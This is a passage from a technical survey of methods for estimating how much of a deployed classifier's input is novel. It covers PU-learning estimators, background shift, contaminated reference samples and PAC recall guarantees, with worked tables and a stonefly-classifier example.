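The retraining made more difference than the choice between Best Bin and DEDPUL. Given the same classifier, DEDPUL had the lower error in five of the eight tests and Best Bin in two. (TED)ⁿ, which uses the retraining, beat both in six. The kernel method KM2 did about as well as DEDPUL on the digits, but its error was 16.8 points on the five CIFAR categories and 33.1 on cats and dogs.

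The test conditions also favoured the older methods. Garg and colleagues used labelled examples of both classes to choose the best point to stop training for every method marked as needing early stopping, including the four on the right of the table, but not for (TED)ⁿ. An operator without labelled novel inputs can't choose the stopping point this way. When Garg and colleagues tried a stopping rule from the DEDPUL work that needs no such labels, a ResNet classifier's accuracy on the five CIFAR categories fell from 78.3% to 60.4%, and the share estimates also got worse.

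### What a poor classifier does to the estimate

The three rows for the five CIFAR categories differ only in the network, yet the error of (TED)ⁿ ranges from 2.6 to 22.5 points. This is partly because a score gives some different inputs the same value. Jain and colleagues prove that, for any score, this can lower α0 but never raise it. A perfect classifier's score leaves α0 unchanged, but a poor score mixes novel inputs into every group of familiar ones, so no group shows the full drop in frequency.

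The classifier doesn't have to be perfect for this. Ivanov notes that α0 stays the same as long as all inputs with the same score have the same ratio of reference to deployment density, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities. Best Bin has a weaker requirement, that no novel inputs score above some cutoff. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two triangular clouds of points on opposite sides of a horizontal gap. A straight-line classifier trained on the reference and deployment samples is tilted, so it ranks many points in the wrong order. But the highest-scoring points are all familiar, which is enough for Best Bin.

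When the operator computes the estimate of α on held-out inputs, memorisation lowers it by making the scores of familiar and novel inputs harder to separate. If the operator uses the training inputs instead, a network that had memorised everything would put no deployment inputs in the top bin, so the estimate would be 100%. Garg and colleagues therefore hold out 20% of the data for estimating the share, and DEDPUL scores each input with a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

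### Nine estimators on the same data

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on artificial data with nine features. They drew each feature of a familiar input from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In novel inputs, three or four randomly chosen features had a mean of 3 instead, so there were many kinds of novelty. The two groups overlapped little, which makes α0 nearly equal to α. They tested novel shares of 10%, 20% and 40% with samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, and repeated each setting 100 times.

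| Estimator | What it works on | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| KM1 and KM2 | The inputs themselves | High, severely so when the share and samples are small |
| KM1 and KM2 on scores | Anomaly scores | High, but slightly less so |
| Patra–Sen with bootstrap | Anomaly scores | High |
| Patra–Sen with classifier | Random forest scores | None reported |
| ROC slope, two versions | Random forest or kernel logistic regression scores | Low |
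| Spy | Random forest scores | Doesn't approach the true share as samples grow |

The spy method, by Bing Liu and colleagues (2002), mixes some reference inputs into the deployment inputs and trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The scores of these "spies" show how low a familiar input is likely to score, and deployment inputs below that level count as reliably novel. The method then trains a second classifier to separate these from the reference inputs, and its estimate is the fraction of deployment inputs that this classifier labels as novel. It doesn't correct for familiar inputs wrongly labeled as novel, which is probably why more data doesn't remove the error.

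Liu and colleagues ran five of the estimators on six real datasets with 802 to 10,000 inputs per sample, leaving out the four kernel versions because of their computing time. The spy method consistently overestimated α, while the other four gave similar results that generally improved with sample size. The main exception was on Covertype, a forest-cover dataset. There the bootstrap method seriously underestimated α when it used scores from an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that works badly on this dataset. The other estimators used classifier scores and still gave good estimates. Jain and colleagues' theorem predicts underestimation when the score is poor, and here the effect was large enough to outweigh the bootstrap method's usual tendency to overestimate.

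Liu and colleagues recommend calculating three estimates: Patra–Sen with bootstrap, Patra–Sen with a classifier, and the ROC slope with a random forest. They advise using the bootstrap estimate if the three are similar and the ROC slope if they are not. An operator who already knows that a certain detector or classifier suits the data should use its scores. The ROC slope tends to be too low, so it is a cautious fallback if the concern is reporting novelty that isn't there, but a risky one if the operator plans to treat the estimate as a maximum.

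All three methods estimate α0, so they can agree and still be too low when α0 is below the true novel share, α. In one of Ivanov's examples, α is 50% but α0 is 43.2%, so an exact estimate of α0 would be 6.8 points too low if scored against α. Ivanov therefore scores estimators against α0, which can be calculated when the distributions are artificial.

### One pool or two samples

All these formulas assume the two-sample setting, where the reference and deployment samples are independent. For the one-sample setting, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the raised novel share. If c is the fraction of familiar inputs that the operator labels and removes from the pool, the novel share of what remains is

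α / (1 − c · (1 − α)).

If 5% of inputs lie outside the training data, removing 90% of the familiar inputs raises that share to 34.5%. Even a perfect estimator will then return 34.5%, however much data it has. To recover the original share, the operator can multiply the estimate by the fraction of the pool that remains, here 14.5%, which gives 5%. This assumes that every familiar input was equally likely to be labelled.

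The opposite mistake, applying the one-pool correction when the reference inputs were collected separately, makes the estimate too low. With 10,000 deployment inputs and 5,000 reference inputs, the correction would multiply the estimate by 10,000/15,000, turning a correct 5% into 3.3%.

Wang and colleagues measured how this confusion affects classifiers, but not how it affects estimates of α. Most published comparisons use a single pool, even for algorithms designed for two samples. When the researchers put the labelled inputs back into the pool during training, the accuracy of one such algorithm, uPU, rose from 80.2% to 85.9% on one version of CIFAR-10 and from 66.2% to 77.2% on another. Most of the other two-sample algorithms improved too, but Dist-PU fell from 73.5% to 72.6% on the second version. None of the 17 algorithms was best in every case across the four datasets, and some of the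 early, simple ones did well.

They also object to the common practice of tuning algorithms on labelled examples of both classes, since the method is meant for people who lack such examples. They propose two measures to tune on instead. One estimates accuracy from the two samples, but requires knowing the share of novel inputs. The other is the AUROC for telling reference inputs from deployment inputs, which doesn't require the share. A model chosen by AUROC can still be useless for counting novel inputs. When chosen this way, the algorithm P3MIX-E ranked CIFAR-10 inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its accuracy was 50% because its cutoff was in the wrong place.

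### Guarantees when the share is unknown

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) show in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that when α is unknown, a classifier's error rate can be as high as the best achievable rate times the ratio of the larger of α and 1 − α to the smaller. At a novel share of 5%, that ratio is 19, so if the best available rule errs on 1% of inputs, the guarantee allows an error rate of about 19%.

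No algorithm can improve on this factor in general. The proof uses two cases in which all inputs look identical: in the first, 5% of them are novel, and in the second, 95% are. Any learner gets the same two samples in both cases, so it has to choose one answer for both. Calling everything familiar gives a 5% error rate in the first case and 95% in the second, and calling everything novel does the reverse.

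The result is more encouraging if some rule under consideration separates familiar from novel inputs perfectly. The learner can then pick the rule that accepts every reference input and as few deployment inputs as possible. Mansouri and Ben-David restate a 2002 guarantee for this method. The number of inputs each sample needs to get the error rate below ε grows roughly as d/ε, where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. The fraction of inputs the rule rejects differs from α, the true novel share, by at most the rule's error rate, so a rule that errs on 1% of inputs gives α to within one percentage point, apart from sampling error.

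### Shares below 5%

Most operators hope that novel inputs are rare, but there is little evidence on how the estimators perform when they are. The comparison by Liu and colleagues included no novel share below 10%, and the main benchmarks of Garg and colleagues used 50%. Garg and colleagues varied the share in further tests, but left out low novel shares for the CIFAR and IMDb data because every method gave trivial results there.

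One likely reason is that the classifier has very little to learn from. When α is 2%, at least 98% of the deployment distribution matches the reference distribution. Given equal numbers of reference and deployment inputs, even the best possible classifier would label only 51% correctly on average, compared with up to 75% when α is 50%. Training is harder still for (TED)ⁿ, which at a 2% share should keep only about 200 of every 10,000 deployment training inputs, and would keep none if it estimated the share as zero.

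A small novel share also makes it hard to choose between classifiers. The AUROC for telling the two samples apart is 0.5 + α · (A − 0.5), where α is the novel share and A is the AUROC for telling novel inputs from familiar ones. Suppose A is 0.9 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. At a novel share of 50%, their AUROCs for telling the samples apart would be 0.70 and 0.65. At 5%, they would be 0.520 and 0.515. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the standard error of each is about 0.004, almost as large as the difference between them.

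Best Bin's margin causes a larger relative error as the share falls. The table below shows this for the bins from the earlier example, plus one that contains everything. The classifier and sample sizes are the same, and every count equals its expected value.

| True novel share | Reference inputs in chosen bin | Estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8,000 | 8.1% |
| 5% | 8,000 | 4.1% |
| 2% | 8,000 | 1.6% |
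| 1% | 9,500 | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 0% |

Chance adds to this error. At a true share of 2%, the estimate from the chosen bin has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. To reduce the standard error to 0.25 percentage points using the purer bin with half of the reference inputs, the operator would need about 320,000 inputs in each sample.

Some algorithms can't report very small shares. Liu and colleagues' bootstrap version starts at 0.5%. AlphaMax, as published, tests shares in steps of one percentage point, and it needs several tested shares on each side of a candidate to measure the change in slope there. If it used five on each side, the lowest share it could report would be 6%. When the true share is zero, any error must be an overestimate, because none of these methods returns a negative number.

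An operator can measure that last error without any novel inputs by splitting the reference sample at random and treating one half as deployment data. The true share of novel inputs is then zero, so the average estimate over many splits is the amount of novelty the method reports by chance. For BugID, the operator could also train the classifier without one of the nine stonefly taxa, then add pictures of that taxon to the simulated deployment sample so that they make up 2% of it. If the estimates don't change, the method can't measure novelty of that kind at 2%.

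## What if familiar inputs shift or the reference sample is impure?

The estimators described so far assume that familiar inputs in deployment follow the same distribution, P0, as the reference sample. For BugID, every new stream would have to hold the nine stoneflies in the same proportions, at the same larval stages and under the same lighting. A background shift is a change in the distribution of familiar inputs between the reference sample and deployment, and the estimators wrongly count it as novelty.

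Take the image types A to D again, and suppose that nothing novel arrives but the mix of familiar images changes.

| Type | Reference | Deployment | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

The lowest ratio is 0.5, so with unlimited data the estimated novel share would be 50%. That estimate corresponds to a mix of half familiar images in their old proportions and half images from a novel source that produces 60% B and 40% C. Much smaller shifts also matter. If A rose from 50% to 55% of familiar images, B and C would each fall by a tenth of their previous share, and the estimate would be 10%. If one familiar type disappeared for a season, the estimate would be 100%.

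The lower bound on α fails too, because it relies on familiar inputs passing a flagging rule at the same rate in both samples. A rule that passes only type A would pass 50% of the reference images and 25% of the deployment images. With 10,000 images in each sample, the operator would conclude with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the traffic is novel. More data would push this false bound closer to 50%.

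A shift can also hide novelty. With the narrow novel source, which produces only C and D, the true share is 20% and the estimate is normally correct. Suppose type C falls from 20% to 15% of familiar images, while A and B keep their relative proportions. Novel images of type C then raise C's ratio to 0.85, the same as A's and B's, and the estimate drops to 15%.

### When only the class frequencies change

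The problem can be solved if the reference inputs have class labels and each class looks the same in deployment. Suppose A, B and C are separate classes. The operator can compare the deployment sample with the reference images of each class in turn, as Sanderson and Scott do, and obtain shares of 25%, 45% and 30%. These sum to 100%, so the estimate of α is zero, which is correct.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) calls this situation open-set label shift. The frequencies of the known classes may change and a new class may appear, but inputs within each known class keep the same distribution. The paper's example is medical diagnosis, where the prevalence of known diseases changes constantly while their symptoms stay the same, and then a new disease such as COVID-19 appears.

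They prove that the class shares can be determined only if some region contains no novel inputs and, within that region, no known class looks like a weighted combination of the others. This condition isn't sufficient, because two different regions may both satisfy it and lead to different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- **Strong positivity:** every known class has some inputs that neither the novel class nor any other known class produces.
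- **Separability:** the novel class never produces an input that a known class could produce, and no known class is a weighted combination of the others.

Under strong positivity, each class has its own anchor set, so the operator could estimate each class's share separately and subtract the total from 1. In practice, the errors in these estimates add up. If an estimator overstates every class's share by a quarter, true shares of 20%, 36% and 24% become 25%, 45% and 30%, and the estimated novel share is 0% instead of 20%.

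Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, avoids this subtraction:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled reference inputs to recognise the known classes.
2. Use its scores and a version of Best Bin to estimate each class's share of the deployment sample.
3. Keep only the relative sizes of these shares, and resample the reference inputs to match them.
4. Compare the resampled reference inputs with the deployment sample, using Best Bin and the retraining procedure from (TED)ⁿ, to estimate α.

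In the example, the inflated shares of 25%, 45% and 30% are in the same proportions as the true ones, so the resampled reference sample is correct. Errors that affect the classes unequally do not cancel. The proof shows that when α is small, a relative error in the resampled reference sample's top bin can cause an absolute error of nearly the same size in α. If that bin holds 3% too many reference inputs, the estimate of a true 5% share could be off by nearly three percentage points, before any sampling error.

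Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets after hiding some classes and randomly changing the frequencies of the rest. The table gives the average error in α, in percentage points. "Class by class" subtracts the separate estimates from 1, and "no correction" applies the Elkan–Noto method as if there were no shift.

| Dataset | Known classes | True novel share | PULSE | Class by class | No correction |
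|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 6 | 27.1% | 5.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 9 | 21.5% | 0.8 | 3.6 | 33.1 |
| Newsgroups-20 (messages) | 16 | 37.3% | 6.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 18 | 31.3% | 4.3 | 31.3 | 8.3 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 24 | 39.4% | 5.4 | 39.4 | 13.5 |
| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 28 | 63.7% | 5.8 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 85 | 29.8% | 7.8 | 29.8 | 4.6 |

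On four datasets, the class-by-class method's error equals the whole novel share, the same error it would have if it reported no novelty. It came close to PULSE only on the two datasets with fewer than ten known classes. PULSE had the lowest error on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where making no correction worked better. PULSE's average error of about five percentage points is tolerable for novel shares between 22% and 64%, but for an operator whose true share is 5%, the error would be as large as the share itself.

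### A model that gives confidence intervals

PULSE reports a single number with no margin of error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, obtain confidence intervals by making a stronger assumption about how the classes differ. They take one known class as a baseline with density f0, about which they assume almost nothing, and require every other class, including the novel one, to have a density of the form

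fk(x) = f0(x) · exp(ak + bk · φ(x)).

Here φ(x) is a list of features the operator chooses, and ak and bk are numbers the method estimates. The features could be the raw measurements, their squares, or the output of a pre-trained neural network.

The normally distributed larva lengths from the earlier example fit this form. When familiar and novel lengths are equally spread out, the logarithm of the density ratio is a straight line in length. When novel lengths are more spread out, it is a curve, which the model can represent if φ includes the squared length. Irreducibility fails in this case, but the density model still identifies the true share because only one combination of share and curve reproduces the deployment distribution.

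The researchers first guess each deployment input's class probabilities. They then fit a logistic regression to the reference labels and these probabilities, use it to recalculate the probabilities, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving. The estimate of α is the average probability that a deployment input is novel. The 95% interval contains every value of α for which the best-fitting model has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

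They describe these as the first statistically valid confidence intervals for open-set label shift. The intervals can have a useful upper end without contradicting Blanchard and colleagues' impossibility result, because the density model rules out the kind of novel source that their proof relies on. The theory also assumes that α is above zero, so an operator can't rely on it to check whether there is any novelty.

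In simulations with three known classes, a novel share of 40% and 1,200 inputs in each sample, the 95% intervals for α contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. The typical error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE. The simulated data came from normal distributions that fit the density model exactly but overlapped in a way that violated the conditions PULSE needs.

The test on real data used 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the novel class. The true novel share was 40%, and the method estimated 41.4%, with an interval from 38.7% to 44.2%. PULSE was slightly closer, at 38.8%, but its estimates for the three known classes were far off, at 11%, 13% and 37% when each class made up 20%. The known classes were equally common in both samples, so the test didn't include label shift. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the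 case where the density model is wrong. An operator has no novel examples with which to check the model's assumption about the novel class.

### When familiar classes change from within

Stonefly larvae grow during the year, so images of one taxon change even if its share of the inputs doesn't. No method can correct for this kind of shift without further assumptions, even with class labels. *Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) proves this with two situations that produce the same data. Suppose the reference sample contains only stoneflies photographed from above, while half of the deployment images show animals from below and the other half show an unfamiliar body shape. In one situation, the animals photographed from below are known stoneflies and those with the unfamiliar shape are a new species. In the other, the reverse is true. Any detector that misclassifies 10% of the deployment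 images in one situation misclassifies 90% in the other.

In that proof, the familiar images in deployment may be of a kind missing from the reference sample. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) shows that detection can remain impossible even when the reference sample includes every familiar kind and strong positivity holds. Its proof uses two known classes and four kinds of input.

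| Kind of input | Known class 1 | Known class 2 | Deployment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 50% |

(The proof works for any small percentage in place of 1%.) Kinds 1 and 2 are never novel, and each belongs to only one class, so strong positivity holds. But the deployment sample contains only kinds 3 and 4. Kind 3 could be a familiar kind that was rare and has become common while kind 4 is novel, or the other way round. The novel share, α, is 50% in both cases, but if deployment were 30% kind 3 and 70% kind 4, α could be 70% or 30%. It could also be zero, if both kinds were familiar.

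Chaudhari and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. The first, the support assumption, is that every kind of familiar input in deployment occurs at least occasionally in the reference distribution. The second is that novel inputs are separable from familiar ones, which fails in the four-kind example because the novel kind also occurs in the reference sample. Under both assumptions, α is the fraction of deployment inputs that the reference distribution could never produce. The frequencies of familiar inputs no longer matter, so α is correctly zero in the shifted example with only A, B and C.

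If separability fails but the support assumption holds, this fraction is still a valid minimum for α. For the narrow source, it counts only type D and is 15% instead of 20%. For the broad source, it is 10%. The operator loses the information in the frequencies of A, B and C, but the minimum stays valid if those frequencies change.

### Limiting false alarms on the reference sample

A finite reference sample can show that some inputs are rare but not that they are impossible, and a rare kind of familiar input may become common. Wald and Saria replace the support assumption with a measurable version, which requires any rule that flags very few reference inputs to also flag few familiar inputs in deployment.

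This assumption is enough to repair the lower bound on α. Let a rule flag a fraction a of the deployment inputs and f of the reference inputs, and suppose a background shift can raise its false alarm rate by at most s. Then

α ≥ 1 − (1 − a) / (1 − f − s).

In the earlier example with alarm rates of 7% and 2%, the lower bound was 5.1% before allowing for sampling error. The bound drops to 2.1% if s is three percentage points and to zero if s is five.

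The operator can't determine s from the two samples, because that would require knowing which deployment inputs are familiar. Wald and Saria suggest measuring the shift between places where nobody expects novelty. A hospital could compare its records with those of a second hospital that has no new patient groups, and search for the rule that flags few of its own records and as many as possible of the other's. BugID's operator could do the same with verified stoneflies from two streams, but would still have to assume that the next stream won't differ by more than these two do. Splitting one reference sample at random doesn't test for this problem, since both halves have the same background.

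Their learning rule trains a classifier to flag as many deployment inputs as possible while flagging at most a small fraction of reference inputs (1% in their experiments). The estimate of α is the fraction of deployment inputs that the classifier flags.

Suppose type D makes up 10% of deployment images, and the familiar 90% has the shifted mix from the first table. Types A to D then make up 22.5%, 40.5%, 27% and 10% of the deployment sample. An estimator based on the lowest ratio would report 55% novelty, while the constrained rule flags only D and reports 10%. Flagging B as well would catch more deployment images, but would also flag 30% of the reference sample, far above the limit. The rule fails if the shift involves a familiar type that is rare enough in the reference sample to fit under the limit. For example, a larval stage that makes up 0.5% of reference images and 20% of deployment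 images would count as novel.

With unlimited data, an ordinary classifier trained to tell the two samples apart would still rank D above everything else, because D never occurs in the reference sample. With limited data, it may mostly learn the background shift, which affects many more inputs than a small novel class does. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified model with normally distributed features and more features than examples. Under certain conditions, the ordinary classifier has an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance, while the constrained classifier exceeds 0.9. When the two samples are equally large, one of those conditions is that the novel share is below about 0.2%.

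### How much the size of the novel class matters

CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, adapts the constrained rule to large neural networks. One network feeds a classifier for the known classes and several novelty detectors, each trained to flag a different share of the deployment sample. After training, CoLOR keeps the detector that flags the most held-out deployment inputs while flagging less than 1% of held-out reference inputs. Training the detectors together takes much less computation than training a separate network for every candidate share.

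The main test used SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. Indoor scenes were familiar, and one type of outdoor scene was novel and made up 7% of deployment images on average. The researchers created a background shift by changing the mix of subtypes within each indoor class, such as bakeries and banquet halls. They report both AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the fraction of flagged images that are novel at different levels of recall. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.07 here.

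| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | AUPRC, no shift | AUPRC, shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary two-sample classifier | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| uPU | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| PULSE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The ordinary classifier and uPU were perfect without a shift, so you can't tell from a benchmark that holds the background fixed how they will perform when it changes. PULSE did poorly both with and without the shift, and the shift within classes violates its assumption.

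CoLOR's advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, its AUPRC was 0.33, against 0.24 for the ordinary classifier. On Amazon reviews, where the shift was between positive and negative reviews and the novelty was a new product category, its AUPRC was 0.54, against 0.51 for uPU. The new product categories weren't perfectly separable from the known ones, so CoLOR tolerates some violation of the separability assumption.

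When the researchers varied the novel share on SUN397, CoLOR clearly outperformed the other methods below 20%, but they caught up quickly above 30%. A large novel class accounts for most of the difference between the two samples, so a classifier trained to detect any difference will detect that class. In Wald and Saria's experiments on mouse cells, every method performed poorly when the novel class made up less than 0.2% of the sample, and the researchers excluded such classes. According to the theorem about equally large samples, the constrained rule should have its greatest advantage at such small shares.

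These results concern ranking and classification, but Wald and Saria found that a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good estimate of α under background shift. On hospital records with a novel share of about 7.5%, applying the Elkan–Noto formula to an ordinary classifier gave the best estimate, even though that classifier ranked the patients worst. The same formula was very inaccurate on the mouse cells. The constrained rule avoided such large errors on both datasets, as did fixing the false alarm rate at 10% and counting the flagged inputs.

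### A new species or a new camera

The support assumption fails completely when every familiar input changes its appearance. A monitoring station's new camera might render colours so differently that none of its pictures match the reference sample. An estimator could then report 100% novelty even if no new species has appeared. These pictures count as coming from outside P0 under the convention adopted at the start, but an operator who sees a high share needs to know whether to add a species or recalibrate the colours.

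Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, tested whether standard anomaly scores can distinguish new categories of image from familiar ones whose appearance has changed. The familiar images came from five CIFAR-10 categories. Some batches were unchanged, some had photometric changes, such as altered brightness or colour, and some consisted half of images from new categories. Three common scores distinguished new categories from unchanged images with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but from photometrically changed images with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57, close to chance. On CIFAR-100, with a larger pre-trained network, the AUROC for the second comparison was 0.65 to 0.68.

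Oda's alternative uses labels for the new batch, with all new categories labeled "other". It trains two small classifiers to tell the new batch from the reference batch. One uses only the image features, and the other also uses the labels. If the labels make the batches easier to tell apart, the relationship between images and labels has changed, which suggests new categories. If the first classifier does just as well, only the images have changed. The method separated new categories from photometric changes with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100.

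Oda acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the standard scores use no labels and judge one image at a time. But the method needs labels, and a network's own predictions can't replace them, because a prediction computed from an image adds no information beyond the image. The labels have to come from another source, such as a person, a second sensor or an outcome that becomes known later. An operator can also photograph known species with the new camera and add the pictures to the reference sample, so that the new appearance becomes familiar.

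### When the reference sample already contains novel inputs

An impure reference sample usually causes the opposite error. Suppose a fraction γ of the reference inputs is novel, of the same kind as in deployment, and that novel and familiar inputs don't overlap. Familiar inputs then make up 1 − γ of the reference sample and 1 − α of the deployment sample. If γ is smaller than α, the lowest ratio is (1 − α)/(1 − γ), and the estimate becomes

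1 − (1 − α) / (1 − γ) = (α − γ) / (1 − γ).

If the true novel share α is 5% and novel inputs make up a share γ of 2% of the reference sample, the estimate is 3.1%. If γ is also 5%, the estimate is zero because the two samples have the same mix of inputs. The estimate is still a valid minimum for α, but it could falsely reassure an operator who wants to rule out a problem. If someone measures γ by checking a random part of the reference sample, the operator can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 1 − γ and adding γ.

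The error reverses direction if the reference sample contains more novelty than deployment does. With 2% contamination and a true share of 1%, the novel kind is half as common in deployment as in the reference sample, so the lowest ratio is 0.5 and an estimator with unlimited data would report 50%. With 10,000 inputs per sample, Best Bin would avoid this mistake because its margin for a group of 200 reference inputs is about 1.5. With a million inputs per sample, the margin shrinks to 0.15 and Best Bin could report 50%.

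Contamination also changes an alarm's false alarm rate. Suppose a reference sample of 1,000 contains 30 novel inputs, and 15 of them are among the 20 highest scores. An operator who aims for a false alarm rate of 2% sets the threshold near the 20th-highest score. Only five of the 970 familiar inputs score that high, so the actual rate is about 0.5%, and the system misses novel inputs that a lower threshold would have caught. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that, for alarms based on conformal p-values, contamination lowers the false alarm rate whenever the novel reference inputs tend to score higher than the familiar ones. If they tend to score lower, contamination can raise the rate above the target.

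They measured the effect on six image datasets, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the familiar inputs and a target false alarm rate of 1%.

| Contamination | False alarm rate | Extra novel inputs caught with a clean reference sample | Extra caught after labelling 50 inputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 79% |

The last column shows the result of their remedy, in which someone labels the 50 reference inputs with the highest anomaly scores and removes only the novel ones. This recovered most of the lost recall. A small, clean reference sample of 50 randomly chosen inputs detected no novel inputs, because the smallest p-value it allows is about 2%, above the 1% target.

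Removing the highest-scoring reference inputs without checking them is harmful because it also removes unusual familiar inputs. When Bashari and colleagues tried it, the false alarm rate rose to between 1.7% and 3.6%. It would also distort an estimate of α. If an operator discards the top 2% of a clean reference sample, similar familiar inputs in deployment have no counterpart in the sample, and the estimated novel share rises from zero to 2%.

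Labelling the top-scoring inputs catches only contamination that the detector scores highly. If pictures of an unlisted species that looks like *Calineuria* had been mixed in with BugID's verified pictures, they would get ordinary scores and stay in the reference sample.

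## Can an alarm threshold guarantee that most novel inputs are caught?

An operator can control the false alarm rate with the reference sample alone, for example by setting the alarm threshold at a score that only 2% of familiar inputs exceed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which concerns unsafe requests to language models, gives a typical guarantee. If the operator sets the threshold using m safe inputs, then with probability 1 − δ the true false alarm rate exceeds the chosen one by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)). For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee does not limit the fraction of unsafe requests that get through.

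To control recall, an operator has to know how novel inputs score. Benchmark researchers can get this from their labels. Many report the false alarm rate at 95% recall, setting the threshold from the scores of known anomalies, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes. An operator doesn't have these scores, but *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) showed that an operator can control recall without labelled novel inputs if they know the novel share, α, or an upper bound on it.

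### Recovering the scores of novel inputs

Their algorithm applies the contamination model to anomaly scores. For any score t, let F0(t) be the fraction of familiar inputs that score t or lower, and let F1(t) and F(t) be the same fractions for novel inputs and for deployment inputs. Then F = (1 − α) · F0 + α · F1, and so

F1(t) = (F(t) − (1 − α) · F0(t)) / α.

The operator can measure F0 and F, so knowing α gives F1, the score distribution of inputs that nobody has labelled. The algorithm has three steps:

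1. Score both samples with the same detector.
2. Calculate F1 at every observed score.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the highest score where F1 is at most q, the fraction of novel inputs the operator is willing to miss.

Suppose α is 10% and q is 5% (the scores are invented).

| Score | Reference inputs at or below it | Deployment inputs at or below it | Calculated fraction of novel inputs at or below it |
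|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 70% | 63.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 81.5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 89.3% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 94.1% | 50% |

The algorithm sets the threshold at 0.5, which catches 95% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on 10% of familiar ones. A threshold of 0.6 would cut the false alarm rate to 3% but miss a fifth of the novel inputs.

The calculation magnifies sampling error because it divides by α, which is 10% here. If chance lowered the deployment figure at 0.5 from 81.5% to 81.0%, the calculated fraction of novel inputs would drop from 5% to zero.

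### How many inputs the guarantee takes

Liu and colleagues prove a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that it holds with high probability and allows a small error, ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system catches at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of novel inputs if each sample contains more than

½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. The last factor reflects the subtraction. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in each measured curve at all scores at once. The formula for F1 multiplies the error in F by 1/α and the error in F0 by (1 − α)/α, and these two factors add up to (2 − α)/α.

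If q, ε and δ are all 5%, the operator gets 90% recall with 95% confidence. The table gives the sample size needed for this, and the recall the theorem guarantees with only 10,000 inputs per sample. The last column comes from tests by Liu and colleagues on the artificial nine-feature data they also used to compare estimators.

| Novel share | Inputs needed per sample for 90% recall | Recall guaranteed with 10,000 | Recall reached in 95 of 100 trials with 10,000 |
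|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7,900 | 91% | 94% |
| 20% | 71,000 | 82% | 93% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 67% | 92% |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 37% | 90% |
| 1% | 34.6 million | None | 85% |

The required sample grows roughly with 1/α², so halving the novel share α roughly quadruples the sample. The operator could guarantee 95% recall instead of 90% by setting both q and ε to 2.5%, which also quadruples the required sample.

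Liu and colleagues describe the bound as fairly loose. When 10% of inputs were novel, samples of 10,000 achieved a recall that the theorem can guarantee only with about 860,000 inputs. The gap arises partly because the proof allows for the largest error anywhere on the two curves, although only errors that move the threshold matter. But the figures in the last column come from one artificial dataset, where familiar and novel inputs overlap little, so an operator can't assume the results will be as good on other data.

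In practice, recall can fall short of its target when samples are small. With 100 inputs per sample and a novel share of 1%, the deployment sample contains one novel input on average, and average recall was 71% instead of the intended 95%. Errors tend to lower recall because the algorithm takes the highest score that passes, so any chance dip in the calculated curve can raise the threshold.

The true F1 never falls as the score rises, so one possible remedy is to smooth the calculated curve so that it never falls either. Liu and colleagues tried this and found no overall improvement. With 10,000 inputs and a novel share of 1%, smoothing raised average recall from 92% to 98% but also raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 50%. The best threshold for 95% recall would have had a false alarm rate of 1.4%.

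An operator with a fixed total number of inputs should split them almost equally between the clean sample and the deployment sample when the novel share, α, is small. According to the formula Liu and colleagues derive, about 52% should go to the deployment sample when α is 10%, and about 61% when α is 50%.

### What the guarantee costs in false alarms

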